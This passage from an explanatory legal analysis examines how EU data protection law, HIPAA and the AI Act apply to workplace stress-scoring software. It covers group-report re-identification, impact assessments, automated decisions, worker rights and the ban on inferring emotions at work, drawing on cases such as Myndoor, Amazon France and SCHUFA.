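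The Council also wants a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would no longer count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them, but the GDPR would still apply to a processor working for the firm. A firm could then perhaps give coded typing records to an AI developer without the GDPR applying to what the developer does with them.

Trade unions, consumer groups and civil society groups were among the critics of the Commission's plan from the start (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In November 2026, a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org). One concern is the right to see one's own data, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights as workers. Cornelißen notes that the Council would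 make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider unfounded or excessive. Workers often can't prove that a hidden score exists until they have asked for their data, so giving companies a wider right to refuse could hurt workers more than the new AI rule does.

Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI rule. Both accounts may be true, because Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

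The European Parliament has yet to agree on its own position. noyb's *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled on the GDPR and the cookie rules by October. Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027, but Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* in December 2026 that a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, had paused the talks. Once Parliament agrees on a position, it must still negotiate a common text with the Council, so an employer that buys a stress tool this winter has to justify it under the current GDPR.

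## Limiting what the employer sees to group results

Vendors often answer these objections by giving each worker their own score and the employer only a group report. If nobody could trace the report back to a worker, the GDPR would not apply to it, and the employer could read it without a lawful basis or an Article 9 exception. But working out one person's score from a small group's average is easier than most people expect.

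### A stress plug-in for Slack and Teams

In May 2026 the Italian data protection authority ruled on a product very similar to the example firm's tool. *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2026), decision no. 342, concerns Myndoor, a start-up near Milan that sells a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams. An employer buys the plug-in, and each worker decides whether to switch it on. If they do, the software analyses the wording of the messages they send, estimates their stress and returns the result with suggestions. According to Myndoor's privacy notice, it deletes the messages after the analysis.

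The Garante opened its inquiry after press reports that public bodies were using the plug-in, and inspectors visited Myndoor on 3 and 4 June 2025. Myndoor told them that the public body they asked about had not bought the plug-in. The decision therefore deals with what employers could do with it rather than what a particular employer had done.

Myndoor declared itself the controller of its users' data, and the Garante accepted this. It compared the plug-in to health insurance or counselling that an employer pays for without learning which treatments workers claim for or who sees a psychologist. The example firm, by contrast, is itself the controller, and its vendor is only a processor.

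Myndoor's clients could also ask for a weekly report on the combined stress level of their users. The system produced a report only if at least 10 workers had the plug-in active at the same time, and on Teams the report covered all of a client's users, never a single department. Clients could view the report on Myndoor's platform but couldn't download the underlying data. If the number of active users fell below 10, the system blocked new and old reports.

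Only one client received a report, and it lost access when its number of users fell. The Garante found that this client had no other information it could use to identify the users, and apparently hadn't asked for any. The Garante concluded there was no proof that any employer had processed the users' personal data, and it imposed no fine.

The Garante did warn Myndoor under Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR, which allows warnings about planned processing that is likely to break the rules. It could not rule out that a future client would work out who Myndoor's users were, so Myndoor must prevent employers from learning users' data, even indirectly through the report. The decision sets no deadline, as PPC Land (2026) notes.

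### Small workplaces and the doctor's role

The Garante wrote that the risk depends on the employer, including its size and the number and characteristics of its staff. A minimum of 10 users protects workers far less in a company of 12 than in a company of 1,000, where the 10 could be almost anyone. In the smaller company they are nearly the whole staff, and the owner may well know which two people never installed the plug-in.

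The Garante also objected to employers having this information at all. It held that workers' stress and wellbeing fall under Article 113 of the Italian code, which bars employers from obtaining facts irrelevant to the job. According to Mondaq, the ban applies whatever the employer's purpose, even prevention.

Myndoor's privacy notice gave its purpose as "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance". According to the Garante, an employer cannot pursue that purpose itself. The Workers' Statute bars employers from carrying out their own health checks on staff, and Italian safety law reserves preventive medicine at work for the occupational physician. The Garante considers this separation of doctor and employer the main safeguard in the system. It also cited the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work.

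It is unclear whether the decision prohibits every group report. If it means that employers may not know anything about their workers' stress, even an average for 1,000 people is prohibited. But the warning is based on the risk that an employer could identify someone, which is small in a group that large. Italian safety law also allows employers some group health information, since it requires the occupational physician to give them anonymous collective results of the staff's health checks. The decision therefore seems more likely to prohibit only group reports that could identify someone. That is more lenient than the view of the Article 29 Working Party, which considered group reports from health wearables unlawful in themselves.

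Myndoor's safest response would be to switch off the report. The Garante told Myndoor to consider disabling functions that lack a legal basis or could conflict with national rules.

### When a group result stops being personal data

Under recital 26, the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information that doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. A purely theoretical possibility of identification does not make someone identifiable.

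Pseudonymised data remain personal for anyone who has the key linking the codes to the names. One question in *EDPS v SRB* was whether they are also personal for a recipient without the key (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in June 2017. It invited them to comment and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without first telling the commenters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform the commenters. The EU's General Court annulled that finding, but in September 2025 the CJEU set the annulment aside and sent the case back.

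The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. They can be anonymous for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind the codes. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that this holds for Deloitte, the recipient in the case, only if it could not lift the pseudonymisation. The SRB, as controller, still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, because the duty to inform depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its test for identifiability corresponds to the one in recital 26 of the GDPR.

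The example firm's vendor could not take its scores outside the GDPR by replacing names with codes. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) uses the controller's point of view to judge whether a processor's data is anonymous. Since the firm can identify its workers, their coded scores are personal data for the vendor too. The draft was open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

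Myndoor has a better argument, because it is a controller and has said that it knows users only by an ID it cannot trace to a person. But the EDPB considers people identified once someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without a name, and a plug-in does this when it returns a separate stress estimate to each user.

An average contains no codes, so whether it is anonymous depends on whether someone could use it to infer a fact about a particular person. Under the EDPB's draft, such an inference counts only if it depends on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests. For example, "Green is a popular colour" is not personal data about Connor, even if someone guesses from it that Connor likes green. If a method of identification succeeds against even one person in a large group, the group report as a whole is not anonymous.

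The firm is still subject to the GDPR even if the report is perfectly anonymous, because the law covers the individual scores behind it. The EDPB also treats anonymisation as a use of personal data, so that step needs a legal basis too.

### Finding one worker's score by subtraction

Suppose 11 people in the Milan office use the tool, and Monday's group report shows an average of 50. One of them then leaves the company. The next report shows an average of 46 for the other 10, whose own scores have not changed. Anyone who sees both reports can calculate the leaver's score:

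- total for the first week: 11 × 50 = 550
- total for the second week: 10 × 46 = 460
- the leaver's score: 550 − 460 = 90

Both reports meet Myndoor's minimum of 10 users and neither contains a name, but everyone in the office knows who left. The same calculation reveals the score of someone who joins or goes on parental leave.

It can also work within a single week if two groups overlap. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them, so the sixth must earn €70,000. Myndoor's refusal to report on single departments was a sensible precaution against this.

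The other 10 scores will change a little from week to week, which makes the answer less exact. If each of them had risen by one point, the leaver's score would have been 100, and if each had fallen by one point, it would have been 80. If the software rounds both averages to whole numbers, the leaver's score could likewise be anywhere from about 80 to 100. But the manager still learns that this person scored far above the average. The EDPB requires only a result that is close and reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, not certainty.

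### When everyone in a small team scores high

Some group reports reveal individual results without any comparison. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which a line manager sees only how many team members chose each answer from 1 to 5. If the whole team took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member has a critical view. Similarly, if a stress report on a team of six lists six workers as "high", the manager knows each member's result.

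Very high averages can have this effect too. Suppose five people average 96 out of 100, for a total of 480. Any four of them can contribute at most 400, so each person must have scored at least 80. If the average were 70, any one of them could have scored 0.

A larger minimum group makes such results rarer, but if all 12 members of a team are in the "high" band, the report still exposes them all. Voluntary use protects people better, because if 10 members of a team of 30 use the tool and all score high, the manager can't tell which 10 they are. The example firm's group version lacks this protection because it scores everyone.

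### What the remedies cost

**Larger groups** make subtraction less accurate because more people's scores can change. If each person's score typically moves by 5 points a week, independently of the others, the estimate of a leaver's score will typically be off by about 16 points when 10 people remain, 35 when 50 remain and 158 when 1,000 remain. On a scale from 0 to 100, an error of 158 makes the estimate worthless. The GDPR sets no minimum group size. For comparison, the US agency that runs Medicare generally doesn't allow tables made from its data to show groups of one to ten people, so a group of 11 would be allowed.

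But large groups hide local problems. Suppose the Berlin office has 200 people, and the nine in sales all score 90 while everyone else averages 50. The office average is then 51.8, less than two points higher than if sales also averaged 50. A manager would probably ignore the difference, even though those nine are the people the tool is supposed to help.

**Fixed reporting cohorts** address the subtraction problem more directly. The vendor decides at the start of each quarter whom the report covers and doesn't publish an average for the same group with one person missing. When someone leaves, it can suspend the report until the next quarter. But with staff turnover of 15% a year, a group of 40 loses one or two people a quarter on average, so the report would be suspended in most quarters. The vendor could instead keep the leaver's last score in the average, but it would then be storing health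 data about a former employee. The next cohort must also differ from the old one by several people, or the employer can do the same subtraction a few months later.

**Added noise** means the software changes each average by a random amount before anyone sees it. The best-developed method, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results. The EDPB's draft includes a similar test, which compares what someone could infer with and without a person's record.

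The table shows the typical error that one standard form of this method adds to each average. The figures are for a common privacy setting, under which one person's scores can change the probability of any set of results over a year by a factor of at most about 2.7.

| People in the group | One report a year | Four reports a year | Weekly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13 points | 51 points | 669 points |
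| 50 | 2.8 points | 11 points | 147 points |
| 200 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points | 37 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.6 points | 7.4 points |

The more reports the employer receives, the more noise each one needs, because the errors would otherwise average out over time. More efficient methods can roughly halve the noise in weekly reports in exchange for a slightly weaker privacy guarantee. Even then, a weekly report on 200 people would be useless, though a quarterly one would be usable.

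With these safeguards, the firm sees only a quarterly average for a few hundred people, which a short anonymous questionnaire could also provide. The firm loses the early warning that was the software's main advantage over a survey.

### The same report under HIPAA

HIPAA's own rules for making health information anonymous, which it calls de-identification, apply here only if the vendor works for the firm's health plan, because HIPAA doesn't cover scores that the vendor calculates for the firm itself. A separate HIPAA rule covers summary information that a health plan may give the employer.

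The regulation, 45 CFR 164.514, allows two methods. Under the safe harbor method, the plan removes 18 types of identifier, including names, e-mail addresses, account numbers, most places smaller than a state and all parts of dates except the year. It must remove these details for the worker's relatives, household members and employer as well. The plan must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a person.

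Under the expert determination method, someone with suitable statistical knowledge has to conclude that the risk of identification is very small and document the analysis. The expert considers what the expected recipient could learn by combining the report with other reasonably available information.

Suppose the health plan's vendor produces the two reports from the subtraction example for a sales team in Columbus, Ohio. Each has the employer's name, the city and the week at the top.

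| Test | The first report alone | Both reports together |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA safe harbor | Passes once the plan removes the employer's name, the city and the week | Passes in the same way, unless the plan knows that the employer can work out the leaver's score |
| HIPAA expert determination | Probably passes if the employer has no other figures to combine with it | Almost certainly fails, because the employer knows who left |
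| GDPR, if the team were in Milan | Probably anonymous for the employer, on the same condition | Personal data about the leaver |

The safe harbor method suits patient records much better than averages. Its list of identifiers to remove sets no minimum group size, so an average for two people could pass. Removing the employer's name from a report sent to that employer achieves little, as does removing the week from a report that arrives every Monday. Federal guidance describes actual knowledge as "clear and direct" knowledge, so a plan that has never considered subtraction may well pass. The GDPR test is what someone is reasonably likely to do to identify a worker, whether or not the controller has noticed the risk.

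Expert determination is closer to the European test, because both consider what else a recipient could find out. The EDPB goes further by recommending regular checks on whether new technology or newly available data have made identification easier. If they have, it treats the data as personal again.

HIPAA and European law also treat coded records differently. HIPAA lets a health plan keep a code that links de-identified records to people, as long as the code isn't derived from information about them and the plan doesn't disclose how to reverse it. In Europe, after *EDPS v SRB*, coded records may be anonymous for a recipient without the key, but they are still personal data for the controller.

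HIPAA also lets a health plan de-identify protected health information without asking the people concerned, and the plan's vendor may do so if its contract with the plan allows it. In Milan, the firm would need a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception to de-identify the data, even if the finished report identified nobody.

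## Carrying out the impact assessment and respecting workers' rights

Whichever version the example firm buys, the vendor calculates a score for each worker, so the firm has to analyse the risks before using the tool in Milan or Berlin. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The firm can take facts about the model from a vendor's ready-made assessment, but as the controller it is responsible for carrying out its own.

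### Why a stress score triggers Article 35

The article lists three cases that always need an assessment, and two of them could apply here. One is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions that seriously affect them, which describes the manager version. The other is large-scale use of special-category data. The GDPR doesn't define "large-scale", so a firm with 200 people in Berlin might argue that its tool is too small to count.

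That argument will probably fail. EU regulators also use a list of nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. The tool has at least five: it scores people, monitors them systematically, uses health data, relies on new technology and involves employees, whom the regulators consider vulnerable. The Italian authority's own list of processing that needs an assessment includes technology that lets employers monitor staff remotely. All three versions of the tool therefore need an assessment.

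A company that decides it doesn't need an assessment must still record that conclusion, the Munich lawyer Helbing writes in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*. A company that skips a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Describing the tool

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) sets out a common form for these assessments. It was a draft, open for comments until 9 June 2026, but in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects every EU authority to accept it readily.

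The description should let an outsider follow a message from the keyboard to the score. For the example firm, it might state that software on each laptop records the timing of keystrokes, that the vendor collects this data and the chat messages every night, and that its model calculates the scores on Monday. It should also state how long the vendor keeps the messages and scores, and who can log in. If anyone in Ohio can log in, the GDPR's rules on sending data outside the EU apply too.

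The stated purpose should be specific enough for the firm to check whether the tool achieves it, such as "warning workers whose signs of strain have risen for a month" rather than "supporting wellbeing". The EDPB's form has a separate field for secondary uses, where the firm can commit to keeping the scores out of appraisals and redundancy decisions, and state whether the vendor may train its models on the messages. The description should also cover people who don't work for the firm, such as customers who write in shared chat channels.

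### Necessity and the duty of accuracy

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

It's harder to tell whether a prediction is wrong than whether an address is. A vendor could argue that a score of 82 is accurate because the model produced it. The UK regulator, the ICO, accepts in its guidance on AI that a statistical estimate needn't always be right, as long as the organisation records it as an estimate. But a manager will probably read "82" as a fact about the worker. The law also links accuracy to purpose, so a score that is good enough to suggest a break may be far too unreliable for deciding who gets a client. In a judgment on credit scores, the CJEU (2023) also included sound statistical methods and measures to minimise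 errors among the safeguards for automated decisions.

In the earlier worked example, only 29% of the tool's flags were correct. For 80% of them to be correct at the same detection rate, the tool could wrongly flag only about 19 of the 900 healthy workers, instead of 180. Field results fall far short of that. The smartwatch model tested by Dei Rossi and colleagues had an AUC of 0.66 for physical fatigue. If the scores of healthy and affected workers follow bell curves of equal width, such a model would catch about 40 of 100 affected workers when set to clear 80% of the healthy ones. It would then flag 220 people, and 18% of those flags would be correct, compared with 10% if names were picked at random.

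The firm must also compare the tool with less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal.

| Means | What the firm learns | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous quarterly survey | Stress by department, as staff report it | Answers without names | Slow, and some people won't answer |
| Team workload figures | Overtime, meetings and absences by team | Existing records, combined by team | Doesn't show how people feel |
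| Private self-test with free counselling | Nothing | Answers that only the worker keeps | The worker has to take the first step |
| Worker-only version | Nothing, if the access limits work | Everyone's messages and typing | Many false warnings |
| Manager version | Each person's score | Everyone's messages and typing | Many false warnings, which managers may act on |

A firm that still wants the tool's weekly warnings could run a trial with volunteers and compare the warnings with their answers to a short questionnaire. It could decide beforehand how many false warnings would lead it to drop the tool. The trial would use health data, so the firm would need to complete an impact assessment first.

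On current evidence, the manager version fails the necessity step. The worker-only version might pass if workers volunteer for it, but a firm would have to explain why it didn't offer them the self-test instead, which uses direct questions about stress and needs far less data.

### How a French court judged Amazon's scanners

The most thoroughly reasoned decision on proportionality at work concerns warehouse scanners. In December 2023 the French data protection authority (CNIL) fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, as its *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes. Each worker carries a scanner, and every scan feeds indicators of that person's work quality, productivity and inactivity. Amazon used these indicators to run the warehouses in real time, plan shifts, assess workers every week and train them.

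Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025, the court cut the fine to €15 million, according to *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest by ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts.

| Practice | The CNIL in 2023 | The Council of State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful | Lawful |
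| Recording scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Recording shorter "latency" | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all the indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |

The CNIL had accepted that Amazon needed precise monitoring for quality and safety, but objected that the company already had many other real-time indicators and that workers might have to justify every interruption. The Council of State found that the three indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

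The court's reasons depended heavily on detail. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court saw the 1.25-second alert as a way to find storage errors, not as pressure to work at a particular speed. The CNIL and the court also seem to have described the latency indicator differently. The CNIL wrote of any interruption between one and ten minutes, whereas PPC Land reports that the court considered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. A narrower measurement is easier to defend, so an employer should describe its indicators precisely.

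Amazon lost the argument over data storage because it could not show why each of its purposes required keeping every indicator for 31 days. The CNIL had suggested that weekly totals would be enough to assess and train staff.

The ruling helps employers who want to measure work closely, but it helps the example firm much less. A scanner measures the time between two scans, such as 1.1 seconds, but a stress score is a guess about someone's health, so the firm needs an Article 9 exception that Amazon did not need for scan times. The limit on storage is also awkward for a stress tool. A month of high scores is better evidence of burnout than one bad Monday, but someone has to keep the scores for at least a month to see the pattern. Storing them on the worker's own device would be easier to justify than keeping a year's history on the vendor's servers.

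### Risks, safeguards and asking the regulator

The next part of the assessment covers risks to workers, which companies easily confuse with their own risks of fines or bad publicity. The company has to estimate how likely and how serious each risk to workers is, then decide what it can do about it. The main entries for the worker-only version might look like this.

| Risk to workers | Safeguard | What remains |
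|---|---|---|
| A low score reassures someone who is ill | The screen states how many cases the tool misses | Some people will still trust the number |
| The tool wrongly flags second-language writers more often | The vendor reports errors by group | A small office can't provide enough people for a test |
| HR demands the scores before redundancies | The firm has no technical access to them | The firm could change the arrangement later |
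| Hackers steal the scores | Short storage and encryption | The vendor still handles everyone's messages |
| Workers stop writing frankly to colleagues | The tool uses typing only | The laptop still records every keystroke's timing |

The firm must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one. It should also seek the views of workers or their representatives where appropriate, as seems to be the case here. They may know about risks that managers don't, such as a team leader who already asks people why they log off at five.

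If the remaining risk is still high, the firm must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, as Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains. Under Article 36, the authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take six more in complex cases. It can also ban the processing. Consultation can't supply a missing legal ground, so the firm would do better to drop the manager version than to submit it.

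The assessment also needs updating when the risks change. If the vendor replaces its model or starts analysing voice calls, the old accuracy figures and list of risks may no longer apply.

### What workers and works councils must be told

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the firm to tell workers who is responsible for the tool, which purposes and legal bases it relies on, who receives the data and how long the data will be kept. The firm must also explain workers' rights, including the right to complain to the data protection authority. Saying "we may analyse IT usage to improve wellbeing" wouldn't be enough, because workers reading it would not expect a weekly health score.

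The information also has to reach the workers. The CNIL found that until April 2020 Amazon had not made sure temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners collected their data. The example firm would make the same mistake if it posted the notice on an intranet that agency staff can't open.

National law gives works councils and unions additional rights. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) describes how German works councils can bring in a technical expert at the employer's expense when the employer introduces AI. The Berlin council could therefore have an expert examine the vendor's accuracy claims before it negotiates. But only about 45% of German workers have a works council. In Italy, tools that allow remote monitoring generally require an agreement with workers' representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate. The next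 section covers the duties that the AI Act adds for high-risk systems.

Employers may not respect these rights. Gaudio and Nogarede report that the French telecoms company Orange didn't consult its works council while working on a tool to record and analyse conversations in real time.

### When a score becomes an automated decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Given the CJEU's judgment on credit scores, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the article may apply even to the manager version, where a human makes the final decision.

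A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept secret how it weighted the factors behind it. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, the agency would owe people no explanation, and the bank would usually be unable to give one.

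Suppose a manager in Berlin chooses between two people for a client project 40 times a year and picks the one with the lower stress score 39 times. Article 22 very probably applies if losing the projects seriously affects someone's pay or career, even though *SCHUFA* involved two companies and here one firm is responsible for both the score and the choice. EU regulators' guidelines have long required meaningful human involvement, which means the person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant information. A manager who simply copies the ranking doesn't meet this requirement.

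The 39 matches alone don't prove that the manager copied the scores, because a good manager may have noticed the same exhaustion. The firm could test this by having managers write down their choice and reasons before they see the scores. If they then change their choice nearly every time the score suggests a different one, the score effectively determines the decision.

Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the worker never invokes it. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. The exceptions for health data are narrower and require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent to the manager version almost certainly doesn't count, so the manager's habit of following the scores would put the firm in breach. A manager who ignores the scores avoids this problem,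 but the firm would then struggle to argue that it needs them.

The worker-only version normally stays outside Article 22, because a private suggestion to take a break has no comparable effect.

### What explanation the worker can demand

When Article 22 applies, workers can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract settled what this means. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why.

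According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment in C-203/22, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. One suitable way is to show how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Helbing adds in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a full description of every calculation step wouldn't be enough either.

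For a worker with a score of 82, a useful explanation might be that the tool read 312 messages, that evening messages raised the score most, and that the score would have been 64 without them. The vendor can get the last figure by removing those messages and running the model again. If the vendor can't explain the tool's scores in this way, the firm shouldn't use the tool for decisions about people.

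Vendors often say their model is a trade secret. The company must then give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the worker may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

### Access, objection and erasure

Workers can ask for a copy of their personal data whether or not Article 22 applies. The firm normally has one month to reply. In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the CJEU held that opinions about a person can be that person's data, so the firm can't withhold a score just because it is an estimate. The reply should include past scores and who received them. In the worker-only version, the vendor should answer such requests itself so that the firm doesn't learn the scores.

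Gaudio and Nogarede found that the right of access is one of the few rights that work reasonably well in employment. Workers in several countries use it to obtain evidence for other disputes, such as claims for unpaid hours. In Italy, a delivery rider used data from an access request to help establish that he was an employee. The Digital Omnibus proposal to restrict requests made for purposes other than data protection could hinder such cases.

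A worker who objects to processing based on legitimate interests can require the firm to stop using the data for most purposes while it considers whether it has compelling grounds to continue. If the objection succeeds, the worker can usually demand that the firm delete the scores, the stored messages and the features calculated from them, just as they can after withdrawing consent.

Erasing someone from a trained model is harder. Scoring a worker does not change the vendor's model, so if the contract bans training on customers' messages, the model should contain nothing about the Berlin staff. If the vendor does train on them, how much the model reveals about a worker depends on its type. A simple formula with 26 numbers, fitted to hundreds of people, reveals hardly anything about any of them. Some methods, including the support vector machines used in the public burnout demonstration, keep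 some of the original records inside the model. A language model fine-tuned on chat messages may reproduce parts of them. A model fitted to one worker's habits is that worker's data, but the vendor can easily delete it.

The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that authorities should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Otherwise, the vendor may have to retrain the model without the data of a worker who requests erasure. Some techniques try to remove one person's influence without retraining, but a firm would need evidence that they worked. Authorities can also order a company to delete a model developed unlawfully. For a vendor with hundreds of customers, the risk of losing the model is a much better reason to avoid training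 on workers' messages than any individual erasure request.

### The UK regulator's guidance as a checklist

The ICO published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Most of it rests on rules the UK kept from the GDPR, so its main requirements are also a convenient checklist for firms in the EU, especially if a firm has to produce a document for each one.

| The ICO's requirement | What the example firm should be able to show |
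|---|---|
| A clear purpose and the least intrusive means | The comparison with surveys and workload figures |
| A lawful basis, and a condition for health data | One ground from each list, for each version of the tool |
| Workers know the nature, extent and reasons | A notice that mentions messages, typing and the score |
| An impact assessment for high-risk monitoring | A version dated before the first recording |
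| Only relevant information, kept no longer than necessary | A storage period for each type of data |
| Access for workers who ask | A sample reply, including the scores |

Most vendors' brochures would give the firm only enough information to fill in part of the first row. If the firm can't complete the second row, it doesn't need to fill in the others, because no notice or storage limit can make up for a missing legal ground.

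### How often anyone enforces these rights

Gaudio and Nogarede wrote their study for a regional chamber of labour in Austria and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats. They surveyed experts in ten EU countries about the work of authorities and courts, and found that workplace data rights are widely under-enforced. Most cases still concerned cameras, e-mail accounts or GPS in company cars, and Article 22 of the GDPR rarely came up outside platform work such as delivery and ride-hailing.

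Bavaria recorded fewer than five workplace complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024. At that rate, an office of 200 people would produce less than one complaint a century. The low rate probably doesn't mean that employers follow the law. In the OECD's survey, 69% of managers in EU firms said their algorithmic systems did not process workers' personal data. Software that directs or evaluates people can hardly avoid processing such data, and an employer who believes otherwise won't start an impact assessment.

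The study is limited because the foundation favours stronger collective rights and most authorities publish too little to count workplace cases properly. Countries also differ greatly. Italy's authority investigates on its own initiative, as its 2026 decisions on Amazon and Myndoor confirm, while Ireland's does much less. Even the same practice can lead to different results. The authority in the German state of Lower Saxony also acted against Amazon's warehouse monitoring, but a court overturned its entire decision.

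Gaudio and Nogarede want unions to be able to bring complaints without a mandate from each worker. Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets member states allow this, but few have done so. It would be particularly useful for stress tools, because a worker who complains alone may have to reveal the score they want to keep private.

### What a worker must prove to get damages

A worker can also sue for compensation under Article 82, but has to prove a breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between them. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, the CJEU held that a breach alone is not enough. But it also held that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so upset over a false label can count as damage if the person proves it. In ZQ's case, the Court added that compensation should make up for the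 damage and not punish the employer. The employer is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise.

National courts can be strict about proof of damage. ACA-Europe reports that in December 2025 the Danish Supreme Court rejected claims over a stolen laptop that held data on about 20,000 residents of a municipality. Fear can count as damage if it is real and has an objective basis, but nobody had shown that anyone opened the files.

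A Berlin worker whose manager saw a false score of 88 would have a stronger case, since someone saw the data. The compensation might still be small. MK, the works council chair in the Workday case, received €200. If 200 workers in Berlin each won that much, the firm would owe €40,000. A worker who missed a promotion could also claim the lost pay, but would have to show that the score was the reason, which the manager may never have written down.

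## Checking the EU bans on inferring emotions at work

A stress tool that complies with the GDPR may still break the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions. The ban has no exception for consent, so a worker in Berlin who wants a weekly score can't make a banned tool lawful by agreeing to it. Whether the ban covers the example firm's tool depends on what data the tool uses and whether stress counts as an emotion.

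### What Article 5(1)(f) forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the vendor and the employer, and it covers companies outside the EU if someone in the EU uses the system's output. The firm therefore couldn't avoid the ban by calculating the Milan scores in Ohio. The 2021 proposal for the Act did not include this ban (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025).

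The most detailed official interpretation is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. It interprets "workplace" broadly, to include cars, temporary sites and virtual spaces, and extends the protection to contractors, self-employed people and job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the CJEU has final authority to interpret the Act. National authorities will probably still use the guidelines as a starting point.

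A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a vendor with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The example firm, with 1,000 workers, is too large to qualify for the lower maximum. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

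### Why typing counts and text may not

The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use that term or mention biometric data, but the European Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data so that its scope matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

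Typing rhythm counts as biometric data under the AI Act, because the Act's definition, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't depend on identifying anyone. The guidelines list keystrokes alongside gait, voice and heartbeat, and their examples of banned systems include software that infers emotions from how a person types.

The ban does not cover written text. The guidelines exclude, in general terms, any system that infers emotions without biometric data, although their example is software that analyses the tone of an article, which is very different from software that reads a worker's chat messages every night.

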